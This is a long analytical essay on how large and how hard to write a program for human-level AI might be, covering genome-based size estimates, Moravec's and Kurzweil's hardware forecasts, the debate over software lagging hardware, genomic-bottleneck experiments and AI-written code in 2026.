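The mathematician and computer scientist Jacob Schwartz argued in Daedalus that the brain can't use the most efficient methods known to computer science. Many of these methods move data through a precise series of steps, and one mistimed or missing operation ruins the result. The brain's wiring seems too imprecise for that. A growing nerve fibre moves across sticky surfaces until it meets a cell with the right chemical marking, so it probably connects to any suitable neuron near the right place rather than to a particular one. In newborn mammals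 about 15 per cent of neurons die, many of them probably because they were badly connected. When experimenters cut nerve fibres, nearby neurons sprout and fill the vacant connections. Schwartz added that evolution proceeds by small changes that each have to be useful, so it could hardly produce a method that is useless until it is complete.

Hillis's experiment suggests that this last limit doesn't always apply to evolution inside a computer. A sorting network is the sort of delicate method Schwartz had in mind, since almost any change to a working one breaks it. The simulation still found good ones, because it gave credit to networks that sorted most of the tests and the computer carried out every comparison exactly. If Schwartz was right about the brain, engineers can use many methods that biological evolution could not, which makes it less likely that a human-level program must resemble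 the brain or arise as it did. Schwartz saw no serious argument for building computers modelled on neural networks, and pointed out that even the Connection Machine had a highly artificial wiring plan.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed with Schwartz about what programmers should write. *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1987) responds to a different paper by Schwartz. McCarthy took him to recommend that researchers pick out sharply defined problems and solve them with exact algorithms. McCarthy thought too few of the mechanisms intelligence needs correspond to mathematical problems anyone can solve.

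His main example was chess. The program Hitech had recently won the Pennsylvania championship using fast search and knowledge from chess books and earlier programmers. Those programmers had discovered, as McCarthy himself did in 1956, that a program can stop examining a move once a reply shows it to be worse than one already considered. If the program tries the best moves first, it examines only about the square root of the usual number of final positions, so a trillion becomes a million. The computer scientist Donald Knuth later analysed the method mathematically, but assumed that moves are tried in random order. McCarthy thought this assumption made the analysis almost entirely beside the point, and guessed that Knuth had chosen it because it kept the mathematics manageable.

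McCarthy didn't think slow search was the main obstacle either. He thought programs were limited because their concepts were too narrow to express common sense, and researchers did not yet know how to characterise the information a person can get and use in a given situation. He expected progress to come from better concepts, which people would write into programs. Training on text has since given language models much of that information, though nobody has characterised it in the way he wanted.

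## The genome as an upper limit on the initial program

Turing hoped to educate a short child program, and Hillis hoped to grow a mind that nobody fully understood, but neither estimated how long the starting program would have to be. Human DNA suggests an upper limit. The argument has four steps:

1. A fertilised egg develops into a person who can learn what an adult knows.
2. The egg's inherited instructions are in its DNA, which has about 3 billion base pairs.
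3. Each base pair is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits. Together they carry 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.
4. The starting program for a learning mind therefore need not be longer than 750 megabytes.

The egg holds two copies, one from each parent, but they are so similar that authors count only one. One copy holds six billion bits, six times Turing's estimate for the imitation game. At 320 bits a line, that is 19 million lines. A thousand programmers who knew what to write and each finished 10,000 lines a year could write it in under two years, or in about 9 to 15 years if a line carries only 40 to 70 bits of information.

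### From 750 megabytes to a few kilobytes

DNA also has to build the liver and the immune system, so several authors reduce the figure. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Human-level software crossover date*, supposed that 2 per cent of the genome is useful and that 30 per cent of the useful part specifies the brain:

3 billion × 0.02 × 0.3 = 18 million base pairs

He rounded this up to 20 million, which is 5 megabytes, and divided it among some 25,000 modules of the cerebral cortex, which left 200 bytes for each. But he warned that an AI's software would not even vaguely resemble the brain's. For instance, he counted about 100 systems in the brain but expected general intelligence to need only 15 to 40.

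Anthony Berglas arrived at a smaller figure in 2008, which Franz (2015) quotes in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*. Berglas started from 715 megabytes because he counted 1,048,576 bytes to the megabyte. He took the 1.5 per cent of DNA that encodes genes and guessed that a tenth of that has to do with intelligence, which leaves about one megabyte. Human and chimpanzee genes differ by about 1 per cent, so he put the difference between the two species' "software" at perhaps 11 kilobytes. Those 11 kilobytes would be a change to an existing program, useless without the rest of it. Franz thinks Berglas could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, but hardly more, and concludes that the algorithm for general intelligence must be simple compared to modern software.

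These percentages probably leave out too much. Berglas counted only the DNA that encodes genes, and Yudkowsky's 2 per cent is about the same share. According to *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024), the sequences that control when and where cells make each protein are at least as important as the sequences that encode the proteins. Those controls largely determine how one set of genes produces both a liver and a brain.

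The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to reverse-engineer the brain by about 2030, based his estimate on compressing the genome instead. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he put the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes. By 2010 he had raised the figure to 50 million, attributed about half of it to the brain, and equated that half with a million lines of code. His example of redundancy was a sequence called Alu, which appears hundreds of thousands of times in the genome. But Alu is only about 300 base pairs long, so even a million copies would make up a tenth of the genome. The copies also differ slightly, and lossless compression has to record the differences. Reducing 750 megabytes to 50 this way therefore looks very optimistic.

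The lowest figure comes from Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, who believes that the whole neocortex, the outer part of the brain, runs one learning algorithm. A programmer who knew this algorithm would mainly need a list of the inborn connections between regions and some settings for each region, such as when it should stop learning. Byrnes's "wild guess" was a few kilobytes for both, and he had very low confidence in it. The estimate excludes the algorithm itself and the other parts of the brain.

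| Estimate | What it covers | Size | Lines at 320 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole genome | Everything inherited in DNA | 750 MB | 19 million |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | The brain's half of the compressed genome | 25 MB | 625,000 |
| Yudkowsky | Useful DNA for the brain | 5 MB | 125,000 |
| Berglas | Genes related to intelligence | 1.1 MB | 28,000 |
| Byrnes | Inborn connections and settings of the neocortex | A few KB | About 100 |

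Only the first row is based on a measurement. The others depend on guesses about which DNA matters, and Byrnes's estimate also depends on a theory of the cortex that may be wrong.

### Cherniak's paradox

In 1988 Cherniak estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 typed pages of genetic "text" were available to specify the brain. He concluded that this blueprint was orders of magnitude smaller than the planned missile-defence software, let alone his estimate of the mind's program. He called this paradoxical, because people usually expect the brain's wiring to be far more complicated than the program it runs.

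His page counts don't quite support this. He treated a million bits as 60 pages, which gives the following lengths:

| Text | Bits | Pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DNA for the brain, by Cherniak's estimate | 1.7 to 5 × 10^8 | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| Missile-defence software, 10 million lines | 3.2 × 10^9 | 192,000 |
| Whole genome | 6 × 10^9 | 360,000 |
| The mind's program, a billion statements | 3.2 × 10^11 | 19 million |

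The missile-defence software is 6 to 19 times as long as Cherniak's blueprint for the brain. But he put the whole genome at only 50,000 pages, about a seventh of the length his own conversion rate gives. If the brain's share of the genome stays the same, correcting this lengthens the blueprint to between 72,000 and 216,000 pages, which may be longer than the software.

The comparison with the mind is stronger, since 19 million pages is more than fifty times the length of the whole genome. But if each of Cherniak's 10 million elements were only ten words long, the mind's program would take 288,000 pages, fewer than the genome.

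The paradox mostly disappears once we separate growing a brain from describing one. DNA guides the growth of a brain that can learn, while Cherniak's program also contains what an adult has learned. Personal memories made up more than two thirds of its elements. A description of the adult's wiring would be much longer than the DNA.

### The cell that reads the DNA

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist P. Z. Myers denied that the genome contains the brain's design. He called the genome the data and the organism's development the program. During development, cells respond to one another and to their surroundings in ways that nobody can read off the DNA. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps control how cells multiply. Its effect depends on several other proteins, which researchers had to discover by experiment.

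Myers (2010) argues in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that the size of a seed puts no upper limit on a process that keeps adding information. He compares Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and announces how little information it takes to create operating systems and computer games.

In terms of description length, the objection is that DNA is a program only a cell can run, and the 750 megabytes don't include the cell, which acts as the interpreter. Mitchell and Cheney discuss a similar comparison with a recipe, which doesn't need to include the chemistry of baking. They add that an embryo has to keep building its own decoders, because each new generation of cells reads the DNA differently.

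The count should include whatever interprets the DNA, as well as the DNA itself. A complete description of a newborn's brain needs the DNA, the laws of chemistry, the initial state of the egg, whatever the womb supplies, and the outcomes of chance events. The basic laws are short and the same for every organism. The egg is harder to measure. It starts with proteins, membranes, and packaging that makes only some stretches of DNA readable. DNA already specifies the proteins, so only their initial amounts and arrangement add information. Most of the egg's extra information probably serves to keep the cell alive and dividing, which is also necessary in the eggs of animals with very different brains.

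Chance may add far more bits to a brain than the genome contains. Even genetically identical animals raised in nearly identical conditions turn out differently, and Myers points out that every pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, is unique. But someone building a mind doesn't have to reproduce the random outcomes in one particular brain. An identical twin's brain has different ones and works just as well, and a random-number generator takes only a few lines of code.

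The reply therefore works fairly well for description length, which ignores running time, but less well for a program that anyone could run. A newborn's brain contains more than 10^25 atoms, and no computer could simulate their chemistry for nine months. A practical program would have to skip the chemistry and directly specify what the neurons and their connections do. Nobody has shown that such a program would fit in 750 megabytes, but it probably would, because much of the genome's work is growing and feeding cells, which a computer doesn't have. For the same reason, Myers seems to exaggerate when he says that a simulation requires complete knowledge of how every protein works.

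### Upbringing and culture

Kurzweil limited his claim to the brain before it interacts with its environment. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) replies that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop properly, depth perception requires the use of both eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language. The post also objects to treating the cortex as one module repeated a billion times, because each copy has its own connections to the rest of the brain and the body.

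This is a good objection to using the genome as a limit on the adult brain. It is weaker against using the genome as a limit on the starting program, because the builder of a machine can provide experience too. Ordinary light and speech are enough for a child, and nobody has to design them bit by bit. The machine would still need suitable senses and the right experience at the right time.

Culture is another input. Mitchell and Cheney describe Developmental Systems Theory, which treats DNA as one of several inherited resources, along with the cell, the environment and, in some species, culture. People who lived 50,000 years ago probably had nearly the same DNA as we do, but none of them could do algebra. A starting program as good as theirs would need teaching before it could match a modern adult. Much of what it would need to learn is already in books and recordings, so programmers would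 not have to write it again, but a complete description of the resulting mind would have to include it.

How much these inputs add depends on what is counted. Hillis estimated that a mind needs about 10^9 bits of acquired knowledge, which is less than the genome holds. A record of every synapse would be far larger.

### The genomic bottleneck

A short genome may contain a good deal of knowledge as well as a method of learning. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of newly hatched turtles heading for the sea.

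Zador reasons that animals that function well at birth have an advantage over ones that must spend a month learning, if both end up equally capable. Learning is useful when the environment changes too fast for evolution to follow. For example, a fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are. If Zador is right, Turing was wrong to hope that a child's brain has "rather little mechanism", though the genome still has to encode whatever mechanism there is.

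The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares humans with *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons. A table of which of the worm's neurons connect takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million. The human cortex has about 10^10 neurons, and a list of their connections would take about 260 terabytes, some 350,000 times the size of the human genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives a ratio of at least a million. The genome must therefore contain rules for making connections, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours".

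Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, tested whether compact rules can produce a network that performs a task before it has any training of its own. They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a larger one. Every neuron in the large network had a binary label. Given the labels of two neurons, the genomic network returned the strength of the connection between them. For handwritten digits, they repeated these steps 500 times:

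1. They trained the large network briefly on the task.
2. They trained the genomic network to reproduce the large network's weights as closely as it could.
3. They replaced the large network's weights with the ones the genomic network generated.

| Task | Weights and biases in the large network | Compression | Score before further training | Score after ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
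| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digits, performance fell to chance, so the arrangement of the weights mattered and not just their distribution. In the video game BeamRider, a network started with nearly its full trained performance after about 3,500-fold compression. For a simulated running cheetah, they report excellent initial performance at 4.9-fold compression and a modest decline at higher compression.

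Compression sometimes helped with new tasks. A network compressed on the photographs learned to read house numbers as quickly as one that received all the original weights. The compressed cheetah ran in a conventional way, while uncompressed ones often tumbled or slid on their backs. It also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. But a network compressed on digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights. On the photographs themselves, compression gave the network a head start but did not make it learn faster.

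Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, used a similar method for memory tasks. In one task, a network receives a stream of zeros and ones and has to report whether the number of ones among the latest digits is odd or even. It starts with the last two digits and gains a module of neurons for each added digit. With 80 neurons in a module, every link between modules has 6,400 weights, so the 38 links needed to reach 40 digits have about 243,000. A second, small network generated all of these weights with orders of magnitude fewer trained parameters, and the number of trained parameters hardly grew as the sequences got longer. In modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the generated connections also withstood random disturbances better than directly trained ones.

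These experiments show that a short description can produce a much larger working network. They don't show that the same is possible for a mind, since the tasks are simple and the compression is far below 350,000-fold. A minor version of Myers's objection also applies, because the compression figures count only parameters and leave out the code that lays out the large network and reads the small one. The compact rules also came from training rather than being written by hand, and the training method passes what a network has learned directly to the next generation, which biological evolution can't do.

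### Copying an adult brain

Someone who copied an adult brain would not need to know how DNA builds one. As with Block's machine that simulates every neuron, the program could be short, but someone would have to collect an enormous amount of data about the brain.

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Two 18-bit numbers can identify the neurons on either side of a synapse, so a list of all the synapses would take about 225 megabytes. The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation based on this wiring. Every simulated neuron followed the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total passed a threshold. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model predicted which neurons would help extend the fly's mouthparts, and experiments on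 real flies confirmed most of the predictions they tested. The simulation had no body and did not learn, so it was far from a complete copy of the fly.

A human brain would require far more data. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published 1.4 petabytes of images of about a cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, images of the half litre of cortex that Cherniak assumed would take up 700 exabytes, or 7 × 10^20 bytes. The resulting list of connections would take up only around 260 terabytes, but it would lack the strengths of the connections and much else that affects how neurons behave.

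### Finding a program of that length

The genome therefore limits the size of a learner, with some allowance for the egg and the difference between chemistry and code, but not the size of an adult mind or the time people would need to find the program. A typist who enters 1,900 bits a minute could copy Yudkowsky's 5 megabytes in about nine 40-hour weeks, but there are 2^40,000,000 possible programs of that length. Yudkowsky's figure assumes that the programmers know exactly what they are doing.

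Most of the time it took the human brain to evolve went into parts we share with other animals. According to Zador, our vertebrate ancestors emerged about 500 million years ago, and the basic organisation of the neocortex was in place by about 100 million years ago. Modern humans evolved only within the last few hundred thousand years. The 11 kilobytes that may separate us from chimpanzees could therefore be a small final change that depends on a long period of earlier evolution.

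Engineers may not need to repeat that work. Byrnes thinks they could get his few kilobytes of connections and settings from existing research on how the brain develops, while Myers expects a "long hard slog" through physiology, molecular biology, genetics and development. Faster computers would help with only parts of such research. They would help much more if an automatic search could find the program, as training found the compact rules in the bottleneck experiments.

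## The dispute over whether software would lag behind hardware

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec argued that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers get faster machines. If so, the date of human-level AI depends mainly on the price of computing.

### Dates from computing power

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, which detects edges and movements at about a million points in the image, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

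100 instructions × 1,000,000 points × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions a second

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated its power at 10^14 instructions a second. That leaves only 1,000 for each neuron, which is probably too few to simulate one, but Moravec had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. He also pointed out that the chess computer Deep Blue, with a thirtieth of this power, had beaten Garry Kasparov. That result fits his estimate if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, but nobody had measured the fraction.

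In the late 1990s, the computing power that a given sum could buy was doubling about every year. Moravec concluded that a $1,000 machine would match the brain in the 2020s. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls his earlier forecasts:

| Made in | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, with an effort like the Apollo programme | In about ten years |
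| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | By about 2030 |

His predicted dates slipped partly because his estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, and partly because nobody paid for an AI supercomputer. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were already powerful enough, and joked that AI lacked two Newtons and three Einsteins.

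Ray Kurzweil, the other well-known forecaster, agreed with his critics that hardware was not enough, but expected the software to lag by only about ten years. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, that difference delays the date by less than eight years. Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware by 2020 and the software to follow around 2030. He thought the "singularity", when machine intelligence would dominate the biological kind, might come in 2040 or 2050. His later book *The Singularity is Nearer* still gives a date of about 2045.

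### Why programs might not keep up

The best-known reason to expect slower progress in software came from Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. His paper *No Silver Bullet* (1986) distinguished the essential difficulties of software from the accidental ones. The essential work is to decide what data a program needs, how its parts depend on one another and what each part must do. The accidental work is to express those decisions in a programming language and make the program run within the machine's limits. In a payroll program, deciding how much overtime to pay an employee who changed jobs in the middle of the month is an essential difficulty, while a bracket missing from the code is an accidental one. Brooks regarded such slips as "fuzz" compared with mistakes in the design.

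Brooks thought that most of the big gains in productivity had come from removing accidental difficulties, for instance through better programming languages. Further gains of this kind are limited by how much accidental work remains. If it takes up half of a project, removing all of it only doubles productivity. For a tenfold gain, it would have to take up nine tenths. Brooks therefore predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade. He was also skeptical of programs that write programs, and quoted Parnas's remark that "automatic programming" had always meant programming in a higher-level language than the ones then available.

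Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought software was getting worse in some ways. In *One Half a Manifesto*, which Edge published in 2000, he described a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Ten years earlier, indexing had taken an hour, but on a much faster laptop the program had to run overnight.

Lanier gave several reasons. For many methods, twice as much data takes more than twice as much work. If the work grows with the square of the amount of data, and both the data and the computer's speed increase tenfold, the job takes ten times as long. Parts of a machine also improve at different rates. The capacity of Lanier's hard disk, for example, had grown faster than the speed of the connection to it. His main complaint was that software is brittle, meaning a small mistake can make it fail completely. As programs grow, more of their code is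 old, and programmers spend more time getting pieces written for different purposes to work together. Faster processors make this worse because companies rush to release new versions that use them, which leaves programmers no time to plan ahead.

Kurzweil advised anyone who missed the software of fifteen years earlier to go and use it. He said programs were slow because users kept giving them more to do. This reasonably answers the indexing example, since the second laptop presumably held far more files. Kurzweil also denied that complex software has to be brittle, and said he knew of no air crash caused by automatic landing software.

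But Lanier was asking whether programs would become good enough for human-level AI. Reliable landing software doesn't settle that, because engineers can state what a safe landing is and test for it. Lanier left open whether unwieldy software was the fault of its programmers or inherent in software, and said that if Moravec and Kurzweil's scenarios had any credibility, this was the most important question about the future of mankind.

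### Two doubling times

Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software developers doubled about every six years, compared with about one year for the price-performance of processors. He based this on his own experience, in which teams of three or four people were doing in a few months what a dozen or more had needed at least a year to do 25 years earlier. If three people working for three months replace twelve people working for a year, productivity has risen 16-fold, which is four doublings in 25 years, or about one every six years.

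Over 30 years, the two rates give:

- Hardware: 2^30, or about 1.07 billion times as much computing per dollar
- Software: 2^5, or 32 times as much software per programmer
- Gap: 2^25, or about 34 million

These figures support Lanier's claim that software was falling behind. They are also consistent with Brooks, because a doubling every six years gives only a threefold gain in a decade.

But the gap doesn't measure how long software would be delayed, because the program doesn't get longer as computers get faster. At 10,000 lines a year each, a thousand programmers would need a century to write the billion lines that Cherniak imagined. If their productivity doubled every six years, they would finish in about 22 years. Ten billion lines would take them about 41 years, so underestimating the size tenfold would add only about 19 years.

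The six-year figure therefore supports Kurzweil's view if the programmers know what to write, but it doesn't include the time they would need to find out. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a commentary on his 2005 book, makes a similar objection. Kurzweil's argument suggests that the software will develop fast in some sense, but doesn't compare its pace with that of hardware or express it in years, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

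Speech recognition, one of Kurzweil's own examples, improved much faster than his six-year rate. In 1985, a $5,000 program recognised 1,000 words, spoken one at a time. In 2001, a $50 program recognised 100,000 words in continuous speech. The number of words per dollar had grown 10,000-fold, doubling about every 14 months. The price probably fell partly because more people were buying the programs. But Moravec's account of Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from 1992, suggests another reason for the improvement. A learning process, rather than the programmers, worked out how each word sounds from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. With this method, the 34 million-fold gap becomes an advantage, because surplus hardware can do work that programmers would otherwise have to do.

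### The complexity brake

Kurzweil expected to learn what to write by studying the brain. In 2001 he thought thirty years was a conservative estimate for modelling its several hundred regions in detail. The engineer Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing, and his software could pick out one speaker against background noise. Going from a dozen regions to about 400 in thirty years would take five doublings, which is no faster than Kurzweil's rate for software. He compared the sceptics to biochemists in 1985, who had spent a year transcribing a ten-thousandth of the genome and thought the rest would take centuries, although a quantity that doubles every year grows ten-thousandfold in a little over 13 years.

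Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves rejected this comparison in a 2011 essay, "The Singularity Isn't Near". According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they saw three ways to get the software: gaining a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They doubted that any of these would succeed by 2045.

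Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake, the idea that the brain gets harder to understand as researchers learn more about it. In the central passage, quoted in the blog post *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that a computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, but evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular purpose. The closer researchers look, the more variation they find, and the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it.

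On this view, sequencing the genome was a poor precedent because biochemists already knew what they were looking for. They had to read more of the same four letters, and better machines could do that faster. Understanding the brain also requires new theories, and the extracts in *Existential risk from AI* describe such advances as irregular and unpredictable.

Kurzweil replied that Allen and Greaves were focusing on details at the expense of the whole. He wrote that modeling a pancreas doesn't require simulating every part of every cell, and that it is enough to work out the basic function of one islet cell (the kind that makes insulin) and extend that to a large group of them. He added that the brain's circuits couldn't all have separate designs, because the genome is too small to hold so many.

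The genome argument rebuts the claim about individual design, but a short set of growth rules can still produce a brain that takes a very long time to understand. The pancreas argument assumes that most of the variation between neurons doesn't affect what they compute. That may be true, but it is part of what researchers would have to find out.

Allen and Greaves also assumed that nobody could create the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Turing and Hillis had both hoped to do without that understanding, and if that is possible, the complexity brake wouldn't slow progress much. Someone who trains a network to recognise speech has to know how to adjust its weights but doesn't have to know how the human auditory cortex works.

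### If the software arrives last

Even if Kurzweil's critics were right that software would lag behind hardware, the delay might not be reassuring. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) considers what would follow if computers passed the power of a human brain long before anyone had a program for human-level intelligence.

If the software comes early, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford. They can run only a few copies at first, and more as hardware gets cheaper. If the software comes late, computers will have improved in the meantime, so the makers can run a great many copies at once, or much faster ones, and use them to develop better AI. This surplus of computing power is called a hardware overhang.

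Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain in 2020, and he expected the software in 2030. If price-performance doubled every year in between, $1,000 would buy the power of 1,024 brains by 2030. A company with $10 million to spend on computers could then start with about ten million copies of the program, compared with the 10,000 it could have run in 2020 if the program had existed.

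Sandberg's summary of the argument, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), gives some evidence that software was the bottleneck. Since 1970 hardware had become a billion times more capable and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machines had not become nearly as much more intelligent. He thought AI needed rare insights and experiments that have to come one after another, so ten thousand people working for one year probably couldn't do what a thousand could do in ten. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual change, while pessimists should expect a late and sharp one. He found it hard to argue coherently for a change both late and smooth.

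He also thought a late change would be more dangerous, because few people would be prepared for it after decades of disappointing progress, and whoever got there first would have reasons to compromise on safety. He considered speeding up work on scanning and copying brains, so that hardware would be the limit instead. But if neuroscience turned out to be the slow part, the same overhang would build up.

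The argument depends on the last missing piece of software making a very large difference. If the late software arrived in many parts, each useful by itself, companies would gradually put their spare hardware to work. Cyc's builders, for instance, expected their program to become more useful as they added knowledge.

Training also changes the argument because it uses up spare hardware before the program exists. Companies now train their leading models on very large computers, which looks more like Sandberg's early case than his late one. But those computers become available again when training ends. As a rule of thumb, a network takes about three times as much arithmetic to learn from a token of text as to produce one. If a company trains a model on 100 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same machines could then produce up to 3 trillion tokens a day, roughly as much as 20 million people would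 say talking for eight hours. In practice they would produce fewer, since generating text uses the processors less efficiently. A trained system can therefore start with a great many copies even if the software did not lag behind the hardware.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Estimates of how long it would take to write a mind assume that people write it. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, reported using AI to port it (rewrite it for another language or system). The port covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. A programmer who finishes 10,000 lines a year would need almost 54 years for that many lines, and a thousand such programmers would need about 20 days.

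At that speed, AI could write Turing's 3 million lines in two months, and as many lines as the human genome would fill in 13 months. Cherniak's billion lines would take 56 years, or less than a year if sixty such projects ran in parallel. How fast people can write code no longer limits program size much.

But Bun already existed, so its developers had decided what every part should do and could check the new program against the old one. Nearly all the remaining work was accidental in Brooks's sense. A program for human-level intelligence couldn't be produced this way, because there is no working version to port.

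A C compiler, which translates programs written in C into instructions for a processor, is a harder test. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote one that can compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects*, a blog post by a developer of the database RavenDB, calls it an impressive feat of engineering but a proof of concept that nobody would want to use. The code it produces runs much more slowly than code from GCC, the standard free compiler, and isn't reliably correct. According to the post, many of the faults come from the compiler's architecture, so programmers can't fix them one at a time. The post estimates that building a compiler fit for real use would cost about as much with AI as without it, but this is one developer's judgement, given without figures for either cost.

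The post also describes vinext, a version of the web framework Next.js that the internet company Cloudflare rebuilt with AI in about a week. Within days, people found several critical security holes in it, including some that the makers of Next.js had already fixed in the original. Compilers and web frameworks are easy cases because good ones already exist for comparison.

Until recently, programmers checked much of their code as they wrote it, since they had to think about each line. Now a model can produce 15,000 lines from a few minutes of prompting, and someone has to check them separately. According to the post, a newly generated line is worth almost nothing until someone has reviewed it. Cherniak had a similar worry about checking a program for the mind. Lanier expected that mediocre software on ever better hardware would at least create many maintenance jobs.

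Figures from the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, also support this. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of software by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Brooks's reasoning allows a rough estimate of coding's share of the work. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, a 30 per cent rise in releases implies that coding had been about 36 per cent of the work. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only 56 per cent. This estimate assumes that the largest measured increase is typical and that the releases are of the same size and quality as before, so the true share could be quite different.

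Sometimes AI makes a program shorter instead. OpenClaw, which connects AI models to a user's email and messaging services, has about half a million lines, most of them written by AI. NanoClaw does a similar job with about 500 lines and has a model add or write whatever else a user needs. But NanoClaw is far larger than that if you count the model's weights. Each user also ends up with slightly different code, so nobody can fix a security flaw for all of them in one place.

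The models that write this code were themselves trained. If they one day wrote a human-level program line by line, it might contain no trained weights, but producing it would still have depended on training. People writing code without these models are no faster than before.

### How the forecasts turned out

Moravec's 1997 forecast of hardware prices has held up well. Katja Grace (2015) of AI Impacts found that prices were roughly three times as high as his curve implied. By her conversion, the brain's 10^14 instructions a second equal about 43 trillion floating-point operations (calculations with decimal numbers) a second. In 2020 Nvidia began selling a graphics card, the RTX 3080, for $699 that was rated at about 30 trillion operations a second, or about 43 trillion per $1,000. That price doesn't include the rest of the computer, and programs rarely reach the rated speed. Kurzweil's estimate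 for the brain was still hundreds of times higher than what $1,000 could buy.

A $1,000 computer did not start to think like a person when it reached Moravec's figure, so the critics were right that hardware alone wouldn't be enough. But Moravec described the main source of the software better than they did. In 1998 he wrote that programmers had coded robot programs by hand when these took up a few hundred thousand bytes, but that most of the content came from examples now that the programs had grown to tens of millions. He expected companies to train programs much as they do today, on large computers "at the factory" with perhaps 1,000 times the power of the machines that would use the results.

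He thought AI research would have to wait for cheap machines, because he wrongly assumed that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. But he had also noticed that a program needs training only once, and that every copy then starts out fully trained. A company can therefore spread the cost of training over millions of users, and several have spent far more than $20 million.

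Kurzweil's predicted route to the software has held up less well. Neuroscientists in 2026 do not have detailed working models of several hundred brain regions, and the thirty years he allowed for them end in 2031. The complexity brake seems a fair description of that research. His date of about 2030 for the software might still be roughly right because of "self-organizing" methods, including neural networks, which he had also written about. These methods let a system become more complex without the brittleness of explicit rules. He thought they would be one ingredient, set up with knowledge from the brain, and said they were no easy shortcut, but they have needed much less of that knowledge than he expected.

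Allen and Greaves's forecast is for 2045, so it can't have failed yet, but their assumption that building the software requires a deep understanding of cognition already looks too strong. Language models can hold conversations and write working programs, though nobody deeply understands how human minds or the models work. Some human abilities may still require that understanding.

Lanier also considered training in the same essay. He imagined a neural network that runs on Linux and grows with Moore's law until it has a moment of insight and rewrites its own operating system. He doubted this would happen because, in every example he knew, the parts of a system that can change quickly can't change very much. Germs soon adapt to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. The weights of neural networks have turned out to be an exception, since a few months of training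 turn random numbers into a program that can translate, converse and write a compiler.

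## Chess and translation: the same tasks done by written rules and by training

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, used rules written by people to look ahead and judge positions. People also set most of the numbers in those rules by hand, and the computer contained no trained network. Its 480 custom chips applied the rules to an average of 200 million positions a second (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*).

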